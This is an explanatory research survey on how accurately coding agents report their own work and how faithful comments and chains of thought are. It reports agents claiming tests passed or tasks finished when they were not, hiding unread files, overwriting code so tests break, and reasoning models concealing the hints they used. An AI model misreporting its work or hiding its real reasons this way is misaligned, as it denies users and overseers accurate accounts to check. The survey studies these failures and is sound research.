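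Tests can also miss a misleading comment when the same model wrote the function, the comment and the tests. If the comment contains an ambiguous phrase, the model may read it as originally intended when it writes the tests. The tests will then pass, even if most programmers would understand the phrase differently and misuse the function. Using a different model to write the tests would help only if it read the phrase as those programmers do.

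## How accurately coding agents report their own work

Anyone who can read code can check whether a comment matches it. A coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself) also makes claims that people can't check by reading the finished code, such as that all the tests passed or that a fix is running on the live website. To check those claims, a researcher needs a record of what the agent did.

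### Descriptions of pull requests

On the code-hosting site GitHub, programmers usually propose a change by opening a pull request, which contains the change and a description of it. The project's maintainers then merge the change into the project or reject it. Coding agents also open pull requests, and Anthropic's Claude Code writes the description automatically, as Watanabe, Li and colleagues explain in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025).

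Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with changes in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They gave each one a similarity score between 0 and 1:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

- Scope, s_s, is high if the length of the description suits the amount of code changed.
- File type, s_f, is high if the agent really changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation.
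- Task type, s_t, is high if the wording suits the label of the task, such as bug fix or new feature.

Gong and colleagues gave file type the largest weight because they consider it the most concrete evidence. They flagged the 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 as highly inconsistent. The rate varied about twentyfold between agents.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Share flagged | Flagged ones accepted | Others accepted |
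|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Two of the researchers also read 974 of the pull requests and sorted the 432 that were at least partly inconsistent into eight types. The most common type, at 45.4%, was "phantom changes", in which the description includes changes that the agent didn't make. In 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or placeholder text. An omission doesn't contradict the code under the definition in the first section, and placeholder text may contain no claims. More than a third of the 974 were in the sample because the score had flagged them, so these percentages are skewed towards the kinds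 of mismatch that the score can detect.

### What the similarity score misses

The formula doesn't account for what the code does. Suppose an agent adds the retry function from the first section and a test, and describes the change as "Adds retries with a doubling wait, plus a test." The function always waits one second, so the description is false. But the agent changed a test file, the wording suits a new feature, and the length suits a small change, so the score could be close to 1. A description that mentioned only files the agent hadn't touched could be flagged for that alone, because the other two parts of the score add up to at most 0.6.

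Gong and colleagues tested the score on 600 pull requests that they had labelled by hand. Its precision was 0.742, its recall 0.548 and its F1 0.63. These figures imply that 42 of the 600 were clearly inconsistent, and that the score flagged 31, 23 of them correctly, and missed 19. They chose the threshold of 0.61 because it gave the best F1 on labelled examples, so the score may do slightly worse on new ones. The 1.7% is the share that the score flagged, and it would need correcting for these errors before anyone could treat it as the true rate.

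Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged cases, and these may not be typical misreports. Of its partly or wholly inconsistent pull requests, 74% were phantom changes. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request isn't empty, and to look for the marker "[WIP]" (work in progress) and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Their advice suggests that in some flagged cases the agent described a plan, then stopped before carrying it out. Such a description is still wrong about the change, but it doesn't claim that the work is finished.

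Copilot also accounts for much of the difference in acceptance. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others, a gap of about 52 percentage points. Without Copilot, the rates calculated from the table are roughly 62% and 82%, a gap of about 20 points. Among the other four agents, the difference was statistically significant only for Codex. Gong and colleagues still found that flagged pull requests were less likely to be accepted after controlling for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. However, maintainers would reject an empty pull request regardless of its description.

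The difference in merge time is also unclear. Flagged pull requests took 55.8 hours on average to merge, compared with 16.0 for the others. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 merged flagged cases and implies an average of about 34 hours, so the other three were probably slow enough to raise the overall average to 55.8.

Whether maintainers accept a pull request is a poor guide to its accuracy. Watanabe and colleagues compared 567 pull requests by Claude Code with 567 by people, and maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's and 91.0% of those by people. They rejected pull requests mostly for reasons such as the size of the change or a better alternative, not flaws in the code.

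Gong and colleagues had only the descriptions and the changes, so they couldn't check a claim that an agent had run the tests. A newer dataset, *AgentLogs* (2026), includes the prompts, reasoning and commands from sessions of agents on GitHub's servers. Nearly all the sessions are Copilot's, so researchers could use the dataset to find out how many phantom changes were abandoned plans. It doesn't include commits, though, which makes it harder to match a session to the resulting code.

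### Work reports checked against the action record

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied work reports, which are agents' accounts to their users of what they changed, ran and established. They analysed SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. Its logs contain the conversation, the commands the agent ran and the output it received.

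Yang and colleagues call a claim "unfaithful" if it is false or if the record doesn't support it. This is slightly broader than "inaccurate" as used in this report, because an unsupported claim may be true. It also differs from "unfaithful" as applied to a chain of thought, because they compare the claim with the agent's work, not with the reasoning that produced the claim.

The researchers drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 reports that clearly described work on a task. One researcher labelled the claims in each report and another verified the labels. At least one claim was false or unsupported in 162 reports, or 37.24% (95% confidence interval about 33% to 42%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

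The 37% may be too low, because the researchers could not settle every claim and may have overlooked some. It also applies to a particular group, the developers in SWE-chat, who are early adopters working on public projects. Sessions whose results they threw away may be missing from the dataset.

### Four kinds of inaccurate claim

Yang and colleagues used a different set of reports to study what kinds of mistake agents make. In each, a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. The researchers could classify 339 of these claims. Some fit more than one category, so the shares in the table total slightly more than 100%.

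| Category | Share | What the agent reported | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14 | The agent had added four tasks, making ten |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A fix was "already on that PR" | Maintainers had merged that pull request over an hour before the agent wrote the fix |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", for changes to a contributor's pull request | The agent had sent the changes to a different copy of the project |
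| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | A certain browser function produces a stream without any sound | The agent had never tested that function separately from the other possible causes |

In many of these cases the agent had done real work. In one, it had combined two versions of the code, passed 225 tests and uploaded the result before it reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the main copy of the project, while the pull request took its code from the contributor's own copy. Someone who checked only that the tests passed would have missed the mistake.

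Agents overstate success in three ways. Most often, they report a task as finished when part of it is not. In other cases, they report that the code works under a condition where it fails, or they treat an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real program. Start-up took 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it, the program hung. Yang and colleagues suggest that an accurate report would have given the test result and added that start-up in the real program was still unchecked.

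The explanation of the missing sound is unsupported but not known to be false. Another agent ran a code checker, filtered its output down to one line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean." The checker can print that line even when it has found errors, so the line didn't justify the claim. A later check found a formatting error.

These shares are based on mistakes that users noticed and agents admitted, so they may not hold for the 162 reports in the random sample. A user is more likely to notice that a feature still doesn't work than that an agent has named the wrong cause.

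### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the record of everything before it, but not the user's later complaints. It works in three steps:

1. It picks out the claims that the record could confirm or contradict.
2. It compares each claim with the record, using the four categories as a guide. For a claim about a test result, it checks what the output shows. For a claim that a fix is in place, it checks whether the evidence concerns the same file and version. For a claim of success, it checks whether the work covers everything promised, and for an explanation, whether anything singles out the stated cause.
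3. It returns a verdict on each claim, with the relevant excerpts and a reason.

They compared it with a plain prompt that asked the same model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The model could search the same record in both cases. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding inaccurate claims and one for recognising accurate ones.

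| Method | Macro-F1 | Precision, inaccurate claims | Recall, inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 93.06% | 90.93% | 86.98% |
| Plain prompt | 80.42% | 78.75% | 59.71% |

These scores imply that about 484 of the claims, or one in five, were inaccurate. FaithDetector found about 421 of them and raised about 42 false alarms, while the plain prompt found about 289 and raised 78. Most of the comment detectors in earlier sections were tested on samples that were half inconsistent, which inflated their precision. FaithDetector's precision was measured on reports with their natural share of errors.

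In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more items appear as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged this mismatch, which the plain prompt missed. In another case, an agent reported that installing software had created a particular file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The human labellers accepted the claim because a successful installation normally creates that file.

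Several features of the test favour FaithDetector. The plain prompt didn't tell the model what the labellers counted as "unfaithful". The team that wrote the labels also gave FaithDetector its guidance, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may share some of FaithDetector's errors. The team also matched alarms only to claims they had already labelled, so an alarm about anything else in a report may not have counted against either method.

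LLM judges did much worse in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which tested whether they could spot agents that claimed success after failing a task. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, no combination of five judges and five prompts had an AUC above 0.65. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of success. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the judges had the sequence of commands and still reached only 0.54, barely better than guessing. A simple detector based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. Giving a judge the action record therefore isn't enough. FaithDetector also divides the report into claims, looks for evidence bearing on each, and uses a recent model, but Yang and colleagues didn't test how much each of these contributes.

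### An audit of one project

Leith's audit of a project written wholly by Claude also covered statements other than explanations of how the code worked. Claude, one of the two judges, rated 94.3% of single facts (such as how many tests had passed) as accurate, compared with about 91% of explanations, 89.3% of diagnoses of what had caused a problem, and 79.4% of proposed fixes. Codex, the other judge, gave similar figures.

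The 79.4% figure is the least relevant to self-description because a proposed fix is partly a prediction. Leith counted a proposal as accurate only if the user adopted it and it worked. Users never adopted 107 of the 712 proposals, sometimes because the change was too costly or risky. If these are excluded, and only proposals that had to be revised or abandoned as wrong count as inaccurate, accuracy rises to 93.4%.

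Some of the factual errors contradicted results the agent had just obtained. It once told the user that four functions were "called millions of times", about half a minute after it had counted the calls and found fewer than 300,000 for the busiest function. In another case it said the user couldn't find a file because the file was in the agent's separate workspace. The agent then looked there and couldn't find it either, because its earlier attempts to create the file had failed. A checker with access to the session record could catch both errors, although neither is about the finished code.

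Claude counted errors in 23.0% of replies, but the true share is probably higher. Leith scored about 3,900 of the 6,818 statements that a reader would be most likely to notice, such as conclusions and summary tables. The 23.0% seems to include only errors among the scored statements, so some replies counted as error-free may contain errors in the unscored ones.

### What developers object to

Leith's project had one user, while *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. A language model searched the conversations for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

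Coding agents misreported the status of their work in 22.58% of the episodes. In one session, a developer asked an agent to verify that a task was finished. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and that the feature worked. When the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a column the code needed.

The 22.58% is the share of complaints that involve misreporting, not the share of agents' reports that are wrong. It would rise if agents made fewer mistakes of other kinds but misreported their work as often as before. Tang and colleagues found that this share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of all kinds became less frequent. But the rise wasn't statistically significant within either setting they studied, code editors or the command line. Misreports made up a larger share of complaints about command-line agents, and command-line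 sessions were concentrated in the later months, so the changing mix of sessions may explain part of the rise.

Counting complaints also misses many inaccurate reports. Yang and colleagues took their admitted cases from 1,221 of these annotations, all from SWE-chat, which has about 5,800 sessions. If those are all the annotations of this kind in the dataset, at most about a fifth of the sessions contained a misreport that the developer visibly objected to. Yet 37% of the sampled reports contained an inaccurate claim, and a session can contain several reports. Developers apparently let many inaccurate claims pass because they didn't notice them, didn't care, or fixed the problem without mentioning it.

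In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed, resolving an objection took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 more minutes of the agent's time, although the median time was 5.6 minutes.

### Reports that leave out what matters

An omission from a comment doesn't count as an error, but omissions matter more in work reports, because the user may have no other way to learn what happened.

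Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much users can learn from a coding agent's reports. They recorded agents working on 37 programming tasks and wrote 4,799 questions about what happened, including failures, decisions and remaining risks. A model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly when it read the full record, but 52.0% when it read only the user's instructions and the agent's reports. The agents themselves answered 93.6% correctly when asked, so the information was available to them. In one case, an agent had noticed that changing a password could cause a server error in certain set-ups, but its reports didn't explain when this would happen.

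Counting only false statements can also change which model looks best. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and describe how they did it. The study counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Another model then judged whether the agent had disclosed that it had not read every file.

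| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed to be complete | Gap not disclosed | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Grok-4.6 looks about six times better than Claude Opus 5 if only false claims are counted. But it admitted less often that it had left files unread, and a user who read its reports would usually not have learned this. Reviews falsely described as complete missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32% for reviews that touched every file.

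These rates are specific to the test. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But the comparison between false claims and silence doesn't depend on how common incomplete reviews are in ordinary work.

### Why 1.7% and 37% don't conflict

The rates in this section range from under 2% to over 50%, but they measure different things.

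| Source | Unit | What counts | Evidence | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Pull request description | Similarity score below 0.61 | Length, file types and task label | 1.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Work report | At least one false or unsupported claim | Action record | 37.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Single claim | False or unsupported | Action record | About 20%, implied by the detector's scores |
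| Leith | Reply | At least one false statement, not counting proposed fixes | Code, history and session record | 23.0% |
| Leith | Single fact | False | Code, history and session record | 5.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Complaint by a developer | The agent had misreported its work | Conversation | 22.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | File review | False claim of a complete review | Record of files read | 35.9% |

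The error rate depends heavily on whether a study scores single facts or whole replies. In Leith's audit, about 6% of single facts were wrong, but 23% of replies contained an error. Longer reports have more chances to be wrong. Gong and colleagues gave each description a single score, so one false sentence in an otherwise accurate description might not affect the result.

The thresholds also differ. Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one false or unsupported claim. When Gong and colleagues chose their threshold, they treated partly inconsistent descriptions as consistent, so the 1.7% is meant to cover only clear mismatches.

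The most important difference between the two methods is probably the evidence they use. If the agent that wrote the retry function also wrote "All tests pass" without running any, the similarity score would still count the text as consistent, because the score doesn't reflect the waiting time or the agent's commands. Yang and colleagues would count the same text as inaccurate, because the code contradicts the claim about doubling and nothing in the record supports the claim about the tests.

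Researchers who study the same sessions can use different rules to decide which claims are unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, also analysed SWE-chat, but they asked whether some action in the log supported each claim. Yang and colleagues were more lenient in at least some cases, accepting, for example, the file that a successful installation would normally create as evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's method classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported, compared with the 20% implied by Yang's results. They used a language model to classify the claims that simple rules couldn't settle. When they checked 99 of these by hand, they found 63 unsupported, while the model had classified only 33 that way. Agreement was so poor (Cohen's kappa of 0.185) that they drew no conclusions from the 35.3%.

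The two datasets also contain different mixes of agents. Codex wrote 72% of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues studied, and its rate was low. If all five agents had contributed equally, the overall rate would have been about 3% instead of 1.7%. In SWE-chat, 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. The pull requests date from August 2025 or earlier, while the SWE-chat sessions are from January to April 2026. Comparing how accurately the two groups of agents describe their work would require checking both sets of descriptions using the same rules and the same kind of record.

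## Whether a comment changes the code written after it

A language model's comments become part of the input for the code it writes next, so a comment above a function can act as reasoning as well as description, and can determine what the function will do before the model writes it.

To test whether a comment affects the code written after it, Pan and colleagues changed the comments and measured the models' pass@1, the share of programming problems a model solves on its first attempt, as judged by tests.

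### Commenting habits and success

Pan and colleagues first compared 88 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 problems from programming competitions. How much a model commented did not track its pass@1, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 81.0% of the problems with comments making up 0.1% of its code output, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 81.5% with comments making up 71.4%. Most models also commented about as much on problems they solved as on problems they failed.

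The kind of comment made no clear difference either. For 13 of the models, a language model sorted each comment line by whether it explained why the programmer made a choice or described what the code does. Models with a higher pass@1 wrote a somewhat larger share of "why" comments (a rank correlation of 0.61), but the result was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several categories. With only 13 models, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. In two models that each solved about 60% of the problems, "why" comments made up 18% of one model's comment lines and 41% of the other's.

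The sorting also had a category for comments that are factually wrong about the code next to them. This is one of the few counts of false comments in code that the same model wrote. The share was 0.7% for one model and 0.2% or less for the other twelve. These figures are weak evidence because the 100 snippets that a researcher labelled by hand contained too few false comments to test whether the judge could recognise them. The judge also had to read the code without running it. Other judges had flagged nearly every function when given a plain prompt to look for mismatches, so a judge's rate seems to depend heavily on how the task is worded.

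Comparing models' commenting habits can't show whether comments affect the code, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, a model that reasons at length before writing the program may have little left to work out in comments.

### Comments from a stronger model

In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues had three stronger models write 5 to 15 lines of comments explaining their approach to each problem, followed by a solution. The researchers kept only the comments, placed them at the start of a weaker model's answer as if it had written them, and had the weaker model continue. They tested the stronger model's own solution to see whether its comments described an approach that worked.

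Correct comments raised pass@1 by 17.2 percentage points on average across 12 pairs of models, with gains from 8.3 to 25.9 points. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points, and random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9.

The table shows the results for one weaker model, Qwen3-8B, on the 757 problems that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had solved. Gemini wrote the comments.

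| Text placed before Qwen's code | Pass@1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | |
| Correct comments | 70.8% | +17.2 |
| Correct comments, lines in random order | 67.4% | +13.7 |
| Correct comments with one step made wrong | 48.2% | −5.4 |
| Random text | 23.8% | −29.9 |
| Comments for a different problem | 19.6% | −34.1 |

A language model made one step wrong by replacing the algorithm's name or changing a key step so that the approach would fail. It changed 2.3 of about 10 lines on average. These changes removed the gain for all four weaker models. Qwen's score was 22.6 points lower than with the correct comments, so the changes turned a success into a failure on at least 22.6% of the problems.

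In one of the problems, somebody typing a word may have held down one key for too long, and the program must count the words they could have meant. For "aabbb" there are four: "aabbb", "abbb", "aabb" and "aab". The correct formula subtracts one from the length of each run of identical letters, adds up the results, and adds one: (2 − 1) + (3 − 1) + 1 = 4. Without comments from Gemini, Qwen multiplied the lengths of the runs, which gives 6. With Gemini's comments, which stated the correct formula, Qwen wrote code that used it and passed the tests.

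Shuffling the comment lines preserved about two-thirds of the average gain, so the comments seem to work mostly as separate hints, such as "add, don't multiply", and less as a derivation in which each step depends on the one before. Rewording them or making them sound less confident had little effect. When Pan and colleagues made them vague without making them false, pass@1 fell by 7.0 points for Qwen and 5.3 for Seed-Coder-8B. Vague comments are hard for code to contradict, but they also give the model less information.

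### What the experiment says about a model's own comments

The comments came from stronger models, so the gain partly measures what a weaker model can do with somebody else's solution. A model's own comments can't supply knowledge that it lacks. When Pan and colleagues tried nine prompts that asked for different amounts and styles of commenting, only one produced a statistically significant gain for any of the four weaker models. Qwen improved by 4.4 points when told to write detailed comments, which Pan and colleagues put at about 24% of its gain from correct external comments. (They measured the two gains on different sets of problems. On the full set, where some of the external comments were wrong, those comments raised Qwen's score by about 15 points, so the share would be about 29%.)

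Banning comments gives more direct evidence about the ones a model writes for itself. Gemma-4-E4B, whose code output was 59% comments, saw its score fall from 53.7% to 39.2% when told not to write any. GPT-5.4 Nano's score fell by a similar amount, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell by 6.9 points. Grok 4.1 Fast, which hardly commented, barely changed. Two other heavy commenters, Qwen3-235B and MiMo-V2-Flash, also showed no significant change, but about a quarter of their code output was still comments. This suggests that some models do part of their reasoning in comments. However, the instruction may have changed more than the comments, and GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly higher under it.

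The four weaker models were also small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Larger models might be better at noticing wrong comments, or might depend less on comments.

Pan and colleagues also used comments from the stronger models' failed solutions, and these comments neither helped nor hurt reliably. This comparison is hard to interpret because the stronger models failed on the harder problems. Without any comments, Qwen solved only about 3% of the problems Gemini had failed, so bad comments could hardly lower its score. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mainly on the altered comments and the comments for other problems, both of which they tested on problems the stronger model had solved.

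The main result partly held up when models wrote whole Java and C# classes inside real projects. In Java, correct comments turned 41 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures across the four models. Comments for a different task turned 18 failures into successes and 65 successes into failures. Most results for individual models were too noisy to be significant.

### Inserting errors into a chain of thought

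Changing one step of a comment closely resembles an older test of chains of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced one sentence of a model's reasoning with a mistaken version and had the model continue. If the answer changed, the model was probably using the written reasoning, and if it didn't, the model may have given that answer regardless. This test alters the reasoning itself, unlike tests that plant a hint in the question.

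In one of their questions, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so 7.2% of the population had at least four. When the 24% was changed to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

The effect varied greatly between tasks. Algebra problems scored 0.52 and easy science questions 0.07, on a scale from 0 (the answer never changes) to 1 (it always changes). The model answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly with or without written reasoning, so the reasoning was largely unnecessary there. In algebra, reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 28% to 43%.

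Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern in newer but small models. They used only questions that a model had originally answered correctly. For Gemma-2-9B, inserting a wrong number led to a wrong answer on 3.9% of school-level word problems and 64.5% of harder arithmetic problems. A model trained to reason was less likely to carry an error into its answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* also describes reasoning models that often reach the right answer despite an inserted error.

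Pan's results seem to show the opposite, because comments for a different problem usually lowered the solve rate most on easy problems. But the weaker models solved few of the hard problems even without those comments, so their solve rate on hard problems had less room to fall. Jia and Mu avoided this issue by leaving out questions the model couldn't answer.

Jia and Mu distinguish three ways a model can respond to an inserted error. It can follow the error, point it out and correct it, or silently continue as if it weren't there. A model that writes code below a wrong comment has the same options. If it silently departs from the comment, the comment contradicts the code. A model writing in a single pass can't go back and fix the comment, although it can add another one further down. A coding agent can reopen the file and edit the original comment.

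### A benchmark that includes code

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted flawed reasoning into 12 open models on seven kinds of task, including code generation. They compared each model's output with and without the insertion, and called the model "faithful" on an example if it met three conditions:

- Without the insertion, the model's reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion.
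- With the insertion, they still do, or the model explicitly identifies the flaw where it changes course.
- The insertion changes the conclusion of either the model's subsequent reasoning or its answer.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that this behavioural test doesn't reveal the computation inside the model. By this standard, models were faithful in 50.3% of cases overall, ranging from 24.2% for code generation to 70.2% for legal questions.

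The low score for code doesn't necessarily mean that models ignore their reasoning when they program. Suppose a model solves a problem, is given flawed reasoning, explains what is wrong with it, and writes a correct program again. Its conclusion hasn't changed, so it fails the third condition and counts as unfaithful, even though its code agrees with its reasoning. Failures of the third condition made up about half of the unfaithful cases in code generation. The published scores don't show how often the model openly corrected the flawed reasoning in these cases and how often it silently ignored it.

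The inserted reasoning was also less reliable for code than for other tasks. Human reviewers approved it in 13 of 20 judgments, compared with 126 of 140 across all tasks, and two reviewers of the same code example agreed only half the time.

Han and colleagues couldn't insert text into the reasoning of closed models, so in a small mathematics test they put the flawed reasoning in an earlier message. GPT-5.1 often treated it as the user's reasoning and criticised it, so the test no longer measured how the model responds to its own text. Pan's method avoids this problem by placing the comments inside the answer that the weaker model is writing.

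### Consistent but wrong, inconsistent but right

A comment that influences code can make the code wrong while remaining an accurate description of it. The problem about the held key has four possible combinations of comment and code:

| Method in the comment | Method in the code | Comment accurate? | Code correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Add | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply | Multiply | Yes | No |
| Multiply | Add | No | Yes |
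| Add | Multiply | No | No |

A model that follows its own wrong comment describes its code accurately but fails the problem, which puts it in the second row. If it notices the mistake while writing the code and adds instead, it moves to the third row, where the program works but the comment is false. This change would improve its score on a test suite and worsen its score on a comment detector, so the two scores have to be kept separate.

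The third row is probably common in Pan's experiment. When one step of the comments was wrong, Qwen still solved 48.2% of the problems and Gemma solved 74.2%. The altered comments were supposed to describe approaches that fail, so a program that passed the tests must usually have done something different from what its comments said. Pan and colleagues checked 50 of the altered comments by hand but didn't compare them with the resulting code. Some alterations may have been harmless, and some tests may have been too weak to catch a wrong method. Even so, these models must often have written correct code beneath a false comment, so they didn't simply follow the comments.

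Pan's team introduced the errors deliberately, so their experiment doesn't show how often models contradict their own comments. A model that makes a mistake in a comment may be more likely to repeat it in the code, because the same misunderstanding can cause both.

Han and colleagues found a similar separation between accuracy and faithfulness in chains of thought. After controlling for model and task, they found a correlation of 0.09 between task accuracy and their measure of faithfulness, which was not significantly different from zero. Their examples include models that followed flawed reasoning consistently to a wrong answer and models that gave a correct answer with no mention that it departed from the reasoning above it.

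### Outdated instruction files

Coding agents also read project descriptions that someone else wrote. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and OpenAI's Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md. These files often describe the project's coding conventions and can go out of date just as comments do. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such configuration files had never changed since being added.

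Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might say to report messages with Python's "print" function while every module used Python's logging system. Each convention was the requested one in some projects and the existing one in others, so an agent's preference for one of them couldn't explain the results. Claude Code and Codex CLI then added a feature to each project.

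The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code usually noticed the conflict but followed the file anyway. Its closing message described the conflict accurately in all but one of its 80 runs, yet across those 79 runs it chose the file's convention 86.2% of the time. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs.

Codex CLI also changed existing code to fit the file in a quarter of its runs (20 of 80). After 17 of those runs, the code no longer passed the project's original tests. In one project, the agent replaced a structure that those tests needed to import, so they could no longer run. A detector that only compared the file with the code would have recorded an improvement, because the two now agreed.

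Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when code and documentation disagreed, and to report any inconsistencies. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code, both agents reported conflicts in every run, and all the tests passed.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to agents receiving the instruction file as an instruction but the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over tool output so that malicious text in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The added sentence told the agents which source to prefer, and they might have obeyed it whatever the reason for their earlier choices. A stronger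 test would deliver the same outdated description as tool output and see whether agents still followed it.

The projects were also artificial, and in all of them the outdated source was the instruction file. If a team had just adopted a new convention but hadn't yet updated its code, the same sentence would make agents keep using the old convention.

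## What comment accuracy shows about chain-of-thought faithfulness

Researchers can't read the computation that a chain of thought is supposed to describe, so they have to test the reasoning text indirectly. Lanham and colleagues did this by inserting errors into the text. Researchers also often add a hint to the question and check whether the model's use of the hint appears in the chain of thought.

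### The hint test

The test has three steps:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The model gets the same question again, with a hint that points to a different answer. The hint may be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C, or invented metadata that lists C as correct.
3. If the model switches to C, a person or an LLM judge reads its reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

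Researchers set aside the runs in which the model didn't switch, because the hint may have had no effect on them. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the hint probably caused the switch. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint therefore probably leaves out a cause of the answer. But some switches happen by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

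In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% and 19%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint to save space.

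Chen and colleagues also trained Claude in settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer. The questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues thought that leaving out the real reasons might be harder for a model on more difficult tasks.

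### Results from 2026

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches that Young scored, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently more faithful.

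These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but much of the difference may come from the test. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% to 74.8% between the two experiments. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, although the company serving the model may also have updated it.

The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on the judge. The 69.7% comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young's second method, which gave 82.6%, searched for keywords, such as a mention of the professor, and passed only the remaining cases to three other models. Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models by the second method, at 98.9%, but seventh by the first, at 68.3%. For hints attributed to a professor, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. A model that mentions the professor and then claims to have worked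 out the answer independently would pass the keyword search, but a judge could reasonably fail it.

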